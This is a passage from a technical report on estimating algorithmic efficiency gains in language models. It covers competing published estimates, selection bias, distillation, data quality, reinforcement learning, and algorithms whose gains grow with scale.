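The time terms translate into compute. A year of progress multiplies the size term by e^(−a), and a developer could get the same reduction by multiplying N by e^(a/α). In the same way, a year of progress on the data side is worth a factor of e^(b/β) in D. Training compute is about 6ND, so algorithmic efficiency grows each year by a factor of

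e^(a/α + b/β)

The fitted values are α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036, so the exponent is 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 and the annual factor is 2.6. Ho and colleagues' headline estimate, a median over resampled versions of the data, is very close. In that estimate, the compute requirement halves every 8.4 months, which means it falls by a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to annual factors of 6.3 to 1.8. The widely used figure of 3 times a year comes from this estimate.

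By these estimates, nearly all the progress came from using data better, but that split is unreliable. Neither a nor b differs significantly from zero at the usual level. A larger estimate of one goes with a smaller estimate of the other, so their combined effect is much better determined than either alone.

Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of the equation by checking how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The ten best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Some versions let the exponents α and β change over time, which would make efficiency gains larger or smaller at different scales. These versions predicted the data about as well as the main one, so the data cannot rule out that efficiency gains depend on scale.

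### Separating compute from time

Developers have increased compute and improved their algorithms over the same years, which makes the two hard to separate. The problem is easiest to see in a simpler equation. Let M be a score for a model's capability, and suppose that

M = k × ln C + h × t

where k is the gain from each unit increase in the logarithm of compute and h is the yearly gain at fixed compute. (A constant term makes no difference here.) If compute grows steadily at a logarithmic rate g, then ln C = g × t, and

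M = (k × g + h) × t

The data now give only one number, the slope of M over time, which is s = k × g + h. It is the sum of the contribution from compute and the contribution from algorithms, and any split with the same total fits equally well. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is h/k, which equals

s/k − g

The smaller k is, the less additional compute improves performance, and the faster algorithms must have improved to explain the observed progress.

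*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has the numbers to show how much this matters. It puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, on which the GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Combining this slope with compute growth of 4.5 times a year (g = 1.50) gives a rate of algorithmic progress for each value of k, which can be set beside the study's own estimates:

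| Models used to estimate k | k | Rate from the formula | Study's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 22× | 20× |
| Average of three Llama families | 0.168 | 5.9× | 6× |
| Llama | 0.18 | 4.7× | 5× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 3.5× | 4× |
| All models together | 0.22 | 2.7× | 2.7× |

The simple formula closely reproduces all five estimates, so most of the spread from 2.7 to 20 times a year comes from disagreement about k, which varies by less than a factor of two.

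Estimating k requires models from the same date that used different amounts of compute. The term h × t is the same for such models, so the difference in their scores reflects only compute. If k = 0.168, for example, a model with ten times the compute of another from the same date should score 0.39 units higher, which is equivalent to about eight months of progress at the frontier.

Such pairs are less common than one would like. In a discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an earlier study of image classifiers, its researchers say that the fit can separate the two factors because some models used unusual amounts of compute for their year, and that more such models would help substantially. Training some specially would be an imperfect solution, because techniques designed for large models often perform worse than older ones at small scale, so recent small models would make algorithms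 look less improved than they are.

The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids part of the problem by estimating k within model families. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models in several sizes with the same recipe, so the models in a generation differ mainly in compute. The researchers estimate k for each of three generations and take the average. They use this average to estimate the efficiency of every other model, then measure how fast efficiency rose among the most capable ones. The estimate of k relies on only twelve models from one company, and the researchers do not know why Llama 3.1 gives such a low value.

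Estimating k from all the models together uses far more data, but later models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the regression overstates the value of compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. Adding the release date to the regression should in principle correct this. When the researchers added it, their estimate of algorithmic progress jumped to 20× a year, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×. They warn that the correlation between compute and algorithms makes it hard to attribute progress in such a regression.

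### Developers with better algorithms

Comparing models from the same date works only if their developers had equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that Ho and colleagues' equation assumes this. Efficiency in the equation depends only on the date, so a university group in 2025 would have the same algorithms as Anthropic. In practice, some developers have better algorithms than others, and developers decide how much compute to use after learning from smaller experiments how good their algorithms are.

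Suppose the more skilled laboratories also use more compute. Their models perform well for both reasons, but the equation has no term for skill, so it attributes the whole advantage to compute. This makes the estimate of k too high and the estimate of algorithmic progress too low. The opposite error occurs if more skilled laboratories use less compute, which they might do if their algorithms already give them the leading product. Whitfill considers both cases plausible.

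Whitfill used a simulation to estimate how large the error could be. It combines the actual training-set sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data with invented differences in algorithm quality between developers. In the simulation, the true rate of progress in using data is 45% a year. The regression estimates only 16.5% a year if quality and training-set size have a correlation of 0.5, and 93% if the correlation is −0.5. These estimates depend on how much quality varies between developers, which he had to assume.

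Some evidence on the direction of the error counts against the idea that better laboratories use more compute. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. Because β is in the denominator of the logarithmic growth rate, Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that this rate could be about nine times too high. Correcting for that would reduce the estimated growth from 2.7 times a year to about 1.1 times.

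That correction is probably too large. It changes β but keeps the fitted value of b, although in Whitfill's equations the bias that lowers β also raises b. Correcting both in his simplified model would make b negative if training sets grew by more than about 12% a year, and they grew much faster. A negative b would mean that algorithms had been getting worse since 2012, which is not believable, so selection cannot explain the whole gap between 0.04 and 0.37.

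Ho and colleagues have another explanation. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and scaling laws with quite different exponents look alike over much of that range. Whitfill also acknowledges that the two values of β could differ for many reasons besides selection. Still, Anson Ho, the estimate's lead author, has called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

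Estimating k within a family of models is less prone to this bias, because the same developer used the same recipe for every size. This approach is close to Whitfill's recommendation to run experiments that vary compute or algorithms independently.

### The published estimates

The main estimates so far are these:

| Source | Method | Growth per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Scaling law with time terms, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
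| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | k from model families | 6× | 1–50 (across families) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Fixed performance | 10× | 2–400 (across levels) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40 (95%) |
| Scher | Fixed performance, 2023–2025 | 16× (median), 57× (weighted mean) | 2.1–30,000 (across levels) |
| Scher | Overall judgement | 20× | 2–200 (80%) |
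| Anson Ho, 2026 | Overall judgement | 10× | 2–50 (80%) |

Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI lists a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker that is also 3 times a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40. For Ho and colleagues' result, the essay gives an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, which was recalculated with updated data and is much wider than the one in the original paper. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, which lists the organisation's work on the subject up to September 2026, includes no later estimate of the annual rate.

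The intervals overlap so much that chance could account for a good part of the disagreement. But the estimates also measure different things.

Ho and colleagues studied only pre-training, and their data end in 2023, before training for reasoning became common. The later estimates use benchmark scores, which also reflect improvements in post-training. Public compute figures mostly omit post-training compute, so these estimates include the gains from post-training without counting all the compute that produced them. Scher thinks this matters little for most of the models he used, because their post-training probably took less than 10% as much compute as their pre-training, but he makes an exception for models such as Grok 4.

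Benchmarks can exaggerate progress in other ways. Developers may tune new models to popular tests, and older models look worse on skills that nobody was training for when they came out. Scher also uses each reasoning model's score at its highest effort setting, where the model does much more computation for each answer. Part of the apparent reduction in training compute is therefore a shift to computation during use.

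A more basic difference is that Scher says he measures catch-up, whereas takeoff models need the rate of progress at the frontier. Catch-up is the fall in the compute needed to repeat what a model has already done. Progress at the frontier is how much algorithmic improvements add to what the largest training runs can achieve. Catch-up may well be faster, because later developers know the goal is achievable and can sometimes train on the leading model's outputs. But Scher notes that better algorithms could also be especially valuable at the frontier if extra compute brings diminishing returns there.

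Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 a developer would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released a year earlier, with a twentieth of its training compute. In the comments on his post, a critic who thought his method unreliable forecast about a thirteenth for the same target. The two forecasts were close, but Scher and the critic disagreed about how much of the reduction in compute counted as algorithmic progress, since the critic expected benchmark tuning and heavier computation during use to account for some of it.

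*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 6 a year, based on the most capable models at each date. Using the most efficient models instead, whatever their size, raises the central estimate to 9, with a range of 3 to 40. The most capable models are not always the most efficient, because a developer can make up for weaker algorithms with a larger training run.

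Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known figures: Epoch AI's halving time of about eight months, a gain of about 4 times a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a gain of 3 times a year from Gundlach and colleagues. All three imply halving times between six and eight months. However, the first concerns the compute needed to predict text, the second is an informal guess, and the third comes from the falling price of using open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. These three quantities may not grow at the same rate, so their agreement adds less confidence than three measurements of one quantity would.

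Anson Ho reached his figure of 10 times a year by weighing published estimates and allowing for post-training, and he expects to keep revising it. One comparison he mentions implies a lower rate of 2 to 5 times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. He also finds it odd that growth of 10 times a year over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient, since the two designs are not very different. He suspects that better data and gains that grow with scale explain much of that gain.

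For a takeoff model, an algorithmic efficiency gain of 3 to 10 times a year currently seems the most defensible range. Figures of 20 and above come mostly from catch-up or from the regression that least reliably separates compute from time. The lower end is also weak because Ho and colleagues' data leave out post-training entirely.

### Shares of progress

An estimate of algorithmic efficiency also implies an estimate of how much progress came from compute. Ho and colleagues gave growth factors for 2014 to 2023 of 22,000 for algorithms and about one million for physical compute, which multiply to a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. Physical compute accounts for 58% of that rise on a logarithmic scale. The algorithmic factor corresponds to a halving time of about 7.5 months. Their main estimate of 8.4 months would instead give an algorithmic gain of only about 7,400-fold over the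 nine years, and raise compute's share to 61%.

Both figures are extrapolations. Ho and colleagues did not find even a 10,000-fold gain in their data, because early researchers never trained models with enough compute for such a comparison. They also warn that some innovations work only at certain scales, so a tiny modern model may not match a huge old one.

They also calculated the shares using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. In the earlier example of one year's growth, compute accounted for 28% of the absolute rise in effective compute when counted first and 84% when counted second. Its Shapley share is the average of the two, 56%.

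Ho and colleagues did the same with four factors: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. They took pairs of models and divided up the improvement that their equation predicts between the older and the newer one. Adding the first two factors together gives the share of compute, and adding the last two gives the share of algorithms:

| Older model | Newer model | Compute | Algorithms |
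|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | Gopher (2021) | 78% | 22% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher (2021) | 87% | 13% |

An LSTM is an improved recurrent network, and the transformer design later replaced both. Across all the pairs, compute accounts for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%.

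These shares are not comparable with the 58% because they divide up the improvement in predicting text, not the growth in effective compute. They also depend on which models one compares. For example, only about a year separates the transformer from GPT-2, which left little time for new algorithms, whereas a developer with enough money can increase compute at once. The shares are subject to every weakness of the fitted equation, including the bias that Whitfill describes. The split is more even for image classification, where Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes roughly 45% of progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to larger datasets.

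Forecasters have tended to attribute more progress to algorithms than the Shapley results suggest. In May 2025 Lifland estimated that software, meaning algorithms and data together, contributes 55% of logarithmic growth, with compute growing 4.5 times a year. He first estimated software growth at about 4 times a year, from a mixture of published estimates and his own comparisons of Qwen models. He then raised it to 6.3 times to allow for innovations that help more at larger scale, an adjustment he described as highly uncertain. Without it, software's share would be 48%, so whether software or compute contributes more depends on this adjustment.

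The table below uses the running example's compute growth of 4.5 times a year with faster rates of algorithmic progress. Its last two columns divide the observed improvement of 0.55 capability units a year in proportion to the shares.

| Algorithmic growth | Effective compute growth | Compute's share | Units per year from compute | Units per year from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 13.5× | 58% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
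| 6× | 27× | 46% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 10× | 45× | 40% | 0.22 | 0.33 |

At the ends of Anson Ho's interval, 2 and 50 times a year, compute's share would be 68% and 28%.

The growth factor for algorithms more than triples from the top row to the bottom, but their contribution to capability rises by less than half. The total capability gain is an observed trend, so it does not change with the estimate. If algorithms improved faster than people thought, effective compute also grew faster, and each tenfold increase in it must have produced less capability. A forecaster who raises the estimate of algorithmic growth without lowering the capability gained per tenfold increase will predict too much progress.

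If compute had stayed fixed and algorithms had still improved at the same rate, capability would have risen by 0.23 to 0.33 units a year, or roughly 40–60% of the actual pace. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of 0.3, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Progress would have been slower if the scale effect or the research effect produced some of the measured gains.

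## Gains from data, distillation and reinforcement learning that are hard to assign

Dividing progress between compute and algorithms works best when a developer trains each model from scratch on ordinary text. Many developers now also train on the output of other models, pay experts to write examples, and use reinforcement learning on problems after pre-training. These methods use compute or money that the usual figure for physical compute, C, leaves out. Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency, A, from the progress that C does not explain, so compute missing from C usually makes A look larger.

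### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher supplies a probability for every possible word. This gives the student more to learn from each example than ordinary training, which shows only the word that appears in the text.

In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019), Sanh, Debut and colleagues used this method on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Their student model had 66 million parameters to BERT's 110 million and scored 77.0 on a set of nine language tests, 97% of BERT's 79.5. Anson Ho writes in an essay for Epoch AI that the student took only 3% of the compute that went into BERT. A researcher comparing the two models would therefore estimate a roughly 33-fold efficiency gain.

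The gain depends on who pays for the teacher. If BERT's training cost 100 units of compute and the student's cost 3, the possible accounts are:

| Compute included | Units per student | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Student only | 3 | 33× |
| Student and a hundredth of the teacher | 4 | 25× |
| Student and a tenth of the teacher | 13 | 7.7× |
| Student and the whole teacher | 103 | 0.97× |

With the whole teacher included, distillation saves nothing, and the student is slightly worse than BERT.

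Even the 33-fold saving may be an overestimate. Sanh and colleagues compare DistilBERT's training compute only with that of RoBERTa, a later model trained with far more compute than BERT. DistilBERT trained on 8 chips for about 90 hours and RoBERTa on 1,024 similar chips for a day, so DistilBERT used 2.9% as many chip-hours. If the 3% figure comes from that comparison, the saving relative to BERT was probably much smaller.

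Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the accounting with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Using the approximations from earlier in the report, the full cost of a distilled model is

C = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where N_S and N_T are the parameters of the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the tokens each trains on. The first term is the student's training, the second is the teacher's predictions on the student's data, and the third is the teacher's training. For example, a student with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens costs 6 × 10^20 FLOP by the first term alone. With a teacher of 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, all three terms come to 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 24 times as much.

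Busbridge and colleagues found that when the budget had to cover the teacher's training, ordinary training always gave a better model than distillation did at the same size. Distillation was more efficient only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a certain budget, which was higher for larger students.

Distillation does little to raise the frontier because the student model learns by imitating a model that already exists. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP. Distillation might reproduce that model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 33-fold saving, but a developer who uses another 10^25 FLOP to train a student has no better model for it to imitate. The saving applies only to capabilities that some model already has, so a forecaster who multiplies the largest training run by 33 will predict a model that nobody can build this way.

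There are partial exceptions. Some student models in the Apple-led study by Busbridge and colleagues outperformed their teachers. Developers can also pass gains back and forth between models. For instance, DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from a reasoning model built on its own predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. But such a loop still needs a source of new capability, which in this case was largely the reasoning model's own training.

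Synthetic data, or training text written by a model, raises the same problem. The student's compute total usually omits the compute used to train the model that wrote the text and to generate the text. It can also omit the teacher's reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that training the small Qwen3 models to imitate a large one took about a tenth of the chip time of reinforcement learning and gave better results. A teacher can correct every token, whereas reinforcement learning typically gives one score for a whole attempt.

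The amount of compute that distillation saves varies a lot between tasks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, into Qwen models gave a several-fold saving in pre-training compute on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and a saving of hundreds-fold or more on MATH, a set of competition problems. It estimates that the saving across a broad range of abilities is likely several-fold. Very small student models also lose much more on some tests than on others. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on MATH to the teacher's 97%, but only 34% on GPQA to the teacher's 72%.

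All this makes estimates of algorithmic efficiency too high and compute's share of progress too low. The fixed-performance method is especially prone to this error because distilled models often use the least compute for their level of capability. But distillation can't explain all of the measured progress, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. This is one reason Epoch AI's Ho doubts that the numbers fully add up.

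### Better data

Most definitions of algorithmic efficiency include improvements in data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that this hides the main source of progress, and that forecasters should use separate terms for compute, algorithms and data. He notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better, and he attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tasks used to evaluate models.

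Millidge argues from experience and says he offers no detailed evidence. He proposes testing the claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares models trained on different combinations of recipe and data, using one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. It scores the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, replacing the oldest data with the newest was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and replacing the oldest recipe with the newest was worth a 3.7-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about two-thirds of the combined gain.

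However, the newest recipe and data together gave an improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years, less than the 44-fold product of their separate gains. Apparently, a better recipe could also provide some of the gain that came from better data.

The experiment supports Millidge, though only for small models. Its largest compute budget was about a fifty-millionth of what Grok 4's training used. Small models have little capacity, so they may benefit more from careful data selection than large ones. The researchers also suspect that the main value of newer recipes was to make very large runs possible, which a test at this scale cannot detect. They did not test synthetic data or examples written by experts, which are central to Millidge's argument.

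The results also depend on what the benchmarks test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, patents and computer code, scored much worse than models trained on an older and smaller set of web pages, probably because the tests used ordinary English. Choosing data to suit a test is a form of benchmark tuning that can exaggerate efficiency gains.

Epoch AI's Ho agrees that most of the measured gains probably came from better data. He finds synthetic data and distillation the most persuasive part of the case, and thinks gains that grow with scale also matter.

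Whether data counts as an algorithm matters because good data costs money, so improvements in data depend on spending. Millidge puts the revenue of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at about $1 billion each, most of it apparently from large AI developers. He is unsure but thinks it plausible that spending on data grows by a factor of 3 to 4 each year, about as fast as spending on compute.

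If gains from data depend on spending, slower investment would probably slow both compute growth and algorithmic progress. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year and two-thirds of that growth, in logarithms, comes from data. If data stopped improving when budgets stopped growing, efficiency would grow by a factor of only 3^(1/3), or about 1.4, each year. This is an extreme case, because a constant budget still buys new data every year and better filtering can be cheap, so the true factor would lie between 1.4 and 3. A forecast that holds compute spending constant but keeps efficiency tripling each year implicitly assumes that data spending continues to grow.

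Better data can also bias the split in the other direction. Larger models have usually been trained on better data, so a regression across model sizes can attribute gains from the data to compute.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

From 2024, developers put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, quoted in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, describes this as a change in what developers scale, which until 2023 was mainly pre-training on internet text.

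OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, came out of this change. It writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. To estimate the gain from the new method, Epoch AI fitted a curve to the pre-training compute and benchmark scores of earlier GPT models. It then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On GPQA, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors, so nearly all of the gain counts as algorithmic efficiency.

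The method could understate the gain, because the fitted curve's estimate of the effect of compute includes improvements from better algorithms in later GPT models. It could also overstate the gain for tasks in general, because the benchmarks are weighted towards subjects with answers that are easy to check. Reasoning helped little with creative writing or with guessing where someone took a photograph, and about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

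The larger problem is that reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, and training compute does not include this extra compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI used it to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking, assuming that the model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. Epoch attributed roughly half of the gain to each. If the total gain is a factor of 10 and the halves are equal on a logarithmic scale, each is a factor of about 3.

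Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, uses Epoch AI's data in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* and concludes that most of the gain came from longer thinking. He and Epoch AI seem to disagree mainly because they compare the models differently. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Under Epoch AI's method, the resulting improvement counts as a gain from training. Ord compares the models at equal answer length, where the newer one is only slightly better. His comparison seems fairer for measuring training efficiency, although the newer model could make good use of long answers only because of its training.

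These methods explain much of the rise in AI capabilities in 2025, when pre-training compute grew little and GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that Epoch's capabilities index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a programming test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, though there were few earlier results to compare.

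Compute for reinforcement learning could grow so quickly because it started from almost nothing. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reports that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every few months. Once it makes up a large part of total training compute, it can grow only as fast as that total, which grows about fourfold a year. Measurements from 2024 and 2025 therefore include a catch-up period that developers cannot repeat with the same method.

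Most public estimates of C omit the compute used for reinforcement learning, which makes algorithmic efficiency look too high. The error was small for o1, where reinforcement learning added perhaps 1% to the total, but it is much larger for a model such as Grok 4. A chart that xAI showed at the launch suggested that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pre-training, so an estimate that covered only pre-training would be about half the true total.

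### Ord's case against cheap scaling

Ord bases his argument on charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, a mathematics test, 100 times more computation per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The trend for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more of it. OpenAI's chart for o3, a later model, shows a similar slope.

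He then compares this with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Earlier studies suggest that matching one such step takes about 1,000 times more computation per answer. Matching it with reinforcement learning takes twice as many orders of magnitude, so reinforcement learning compute would have to increase a millionfold.

By that estimate, ten times more reinforcement learning is worth about 10^(1/3), or 2.2 times more pre-training compute. What this does to measured efficiency depends on the starting point:

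| Reinforcement learning before the tenfold increase | Growth in total training compute | Growth in effective compute | Change in measured efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pre-training | 1.09× | 2.2× | 2.0× |
| 10% of pre-training | 1.8× | 2.2× | 1.2× |
| Equal to pre-training | 5.5× | 2.2× | 0.39× |

The method is the same in every row, but it counts as a large algorithmic gain at first and a loss later. Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while no more than doubling the total cost of training. On his figures, this raised effective compute 100-fold, so measured efficiency rose at least 50-fold. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost of training by about a million. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from cheap scaling. After that, most gains would have to come from longer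 answers, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that harder tasks often need longer answers but questions the slope and whether the cost will last. The slope comes from a few points on OpenAI's charts, and better methods could make it steeper. In one study of much smaller runs, an improved form of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of a common alternative. If leading developers achieved a similar improvement, a GPT-sized step would need about 1,000 times more reinforcement learning, not a million times more. OpenAI also had little reason to use this compute efficiently while it was a small part of the budget.

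Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the total cost. This is good evidence against the claim that longer answers will stay as expensive as they are today, but weaker evidence about costs at the frontier, where each new level of capability may again start out expensive.

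Ord's exact multipliers are weak evidence, but his point about the low starting base does not depend on them. Any method that begins at 1% of the budget can grow a hundredfold while roughly doubling the total budget, but it can do so only once.

### When no amount of old compute is enough

The compute-equivalent gain assumes that the old method could match the new one if given enough compute, which may not be true. If the old method's score levels off at 60% however much compute it uses, and the new method scores 70%, the gain is infinite or undefined.

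Long documents are a practical example. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains that the original transformer could in principle handle text of any length, but beyond a fairly short limit its memory demands would have left the chips idle almost all the time. A change in 2019 made longer texts practical but reduced quality, and later designs recovered most of the loss. More chips of the same kind could not realistically have replaced these changes. Similarly, an old recipe may become unstable in a very large run, leaving no working model to compare with the new one.

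Epoch AI warns that a large gain from reasoning may imply a "purely fictional" amount of pre-training, because there is not enough text for a run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4. Synthetic text might fill the gap, but it would probably change the relationship between compute and performance on which the estimate is based.

Researchers can still estimate a gain by extending the old curve beyond the data, but the result depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and two reasonable curves can give very different gains. It also depends on the time allowed for adaptation, since a team with several years might invent the new method on its own and need no extra compute.

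A modeller can instead use the new method as the reference and reset A to 1. Effective compute is then well defined from that date, but no finite factor connects it to the earlier series. A growth rate fitted to either period leaves out the jump between them, so a modeller who wants to allow for another such jump has to estimate its size directly, in units of capability.

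## Algorithms that gain more as compute grows

Some known algorithms save more compute in larger training runs, so part of the algorithmic progress estimated from released models may depend on growth in compute. The most direct evidence comes from researchers who trained small models with old and new methods and measured how quickly each improved with compute.

### How a steeper curve raises effective compute

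As before, let L be a model's loss and L₀ the loss of a perfect model. The difference between them, the reducible loss, tends to fall as a power of training compute C:

Old algorithm: L − L₀ = p × C^(−α)

New algorithm: L − L₀ = q × C^(−β)

Here p and q are constants, and α and β are exponents on compute that set how fast the loss falls as compute grows. (In Ho and colleagues' equation, α and β apply to parameters and data instead.) If β is larger than α, the new algorithm benefits more from each increase in compute.

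Effective compute E is the compute that the old algorithm would need to match the new one, so the two losses must be equal:

p × E^(−α) = q × C^(−β)

Solving for E gives

E = (p/q)^(1/α) × C^(β/α)

and dividing by C gives algorithmic efficiency:

A = (p/q)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the last term is 1 and efficiency is the same at every scale, as in the basic definition of effective compute. If β/α is 1.4, multiplying physical compute by 10 multiplies effective compute by 10^1.4, or about 25. The direct effect contributes a factor of 10, and the scale effect contributes the remaining factor of 2.5.

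In the running example, compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and efficiency by a factor of 3. If β/α is 1.4, compute growth alone would raise efficiency by a factor of 1.8 a year, and new inventions would have to supply only the remaining factor of 1.6. Compute growth would then account for 81% of the logarithmic growth in effective compute, instead of 58%. If training runs stopped getting bigger, efficiency growth would immediately drop from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.6 a year, even if research continued at the same pace.

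### Small gains at small scale

The figure of 1.4 is close to what Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the most important change in language-model design. (This is not the study on falling prices mentioned earlier.) They began with ablations, experiments that remove one improvement from a modern model and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach the same loss.

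Most improvements were small, and none reached a factor of 4. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, earlier in each layer gave a gain of 1.87 times. A better optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters, gave 1.67 times. Different schedules for the size of those parameter changes made less than 5% difference.

The gains from the post-2017 changes also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of about 3.5, but reversing the changes together made the transformer only about 1.3 times less efficient. The 1.3 figure comes from curves fitted to many training runs, and comparing individual runs gives 2.7, so the size of the overlap is uncertain.

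At around 10^15 FLOP, the modern transformer was 6.28 times as efficient as an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues then added rough estimates from other studies for improvements they could not test: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all four factors gives a gain of about 60, while Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000. Either that estimate was far too high or the improvements increase efficiency much more in large runs.

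### The transformer's steeper curve

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million. They took the lowest loss at each level of compute, subtracted an estimated L₀ of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the result. In the revised version of the paper, the exponent is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so doubling compute cuts the transformer's reducible loss by 6.2% and the LSTM's by 4.5%. The ratio of the exponents, β/α, is 1.39.

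The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew quickly even within small runs, from 6.28-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at about 3 × 10^16. The exponent barely differed between the modern transformer and one with the post-2017 changes reversed, or between transformers trained with the better and the worse optimiser. Of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested in this way, only the move away from LSTMs clearly made the curve steeper.

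### A planning error that became expensive

The second large scale-dependent gain came from dividing the compute budget better. Because training compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget must choose between more parameters (N) and more training tokens (D). In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any added compute for a larger model. With ten times the compute, N would grow by a factor of 5.4 and D by only 1.9. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Later work traced the earlier error partly to the small size of Kaplan's models and to how his team counted parameters.

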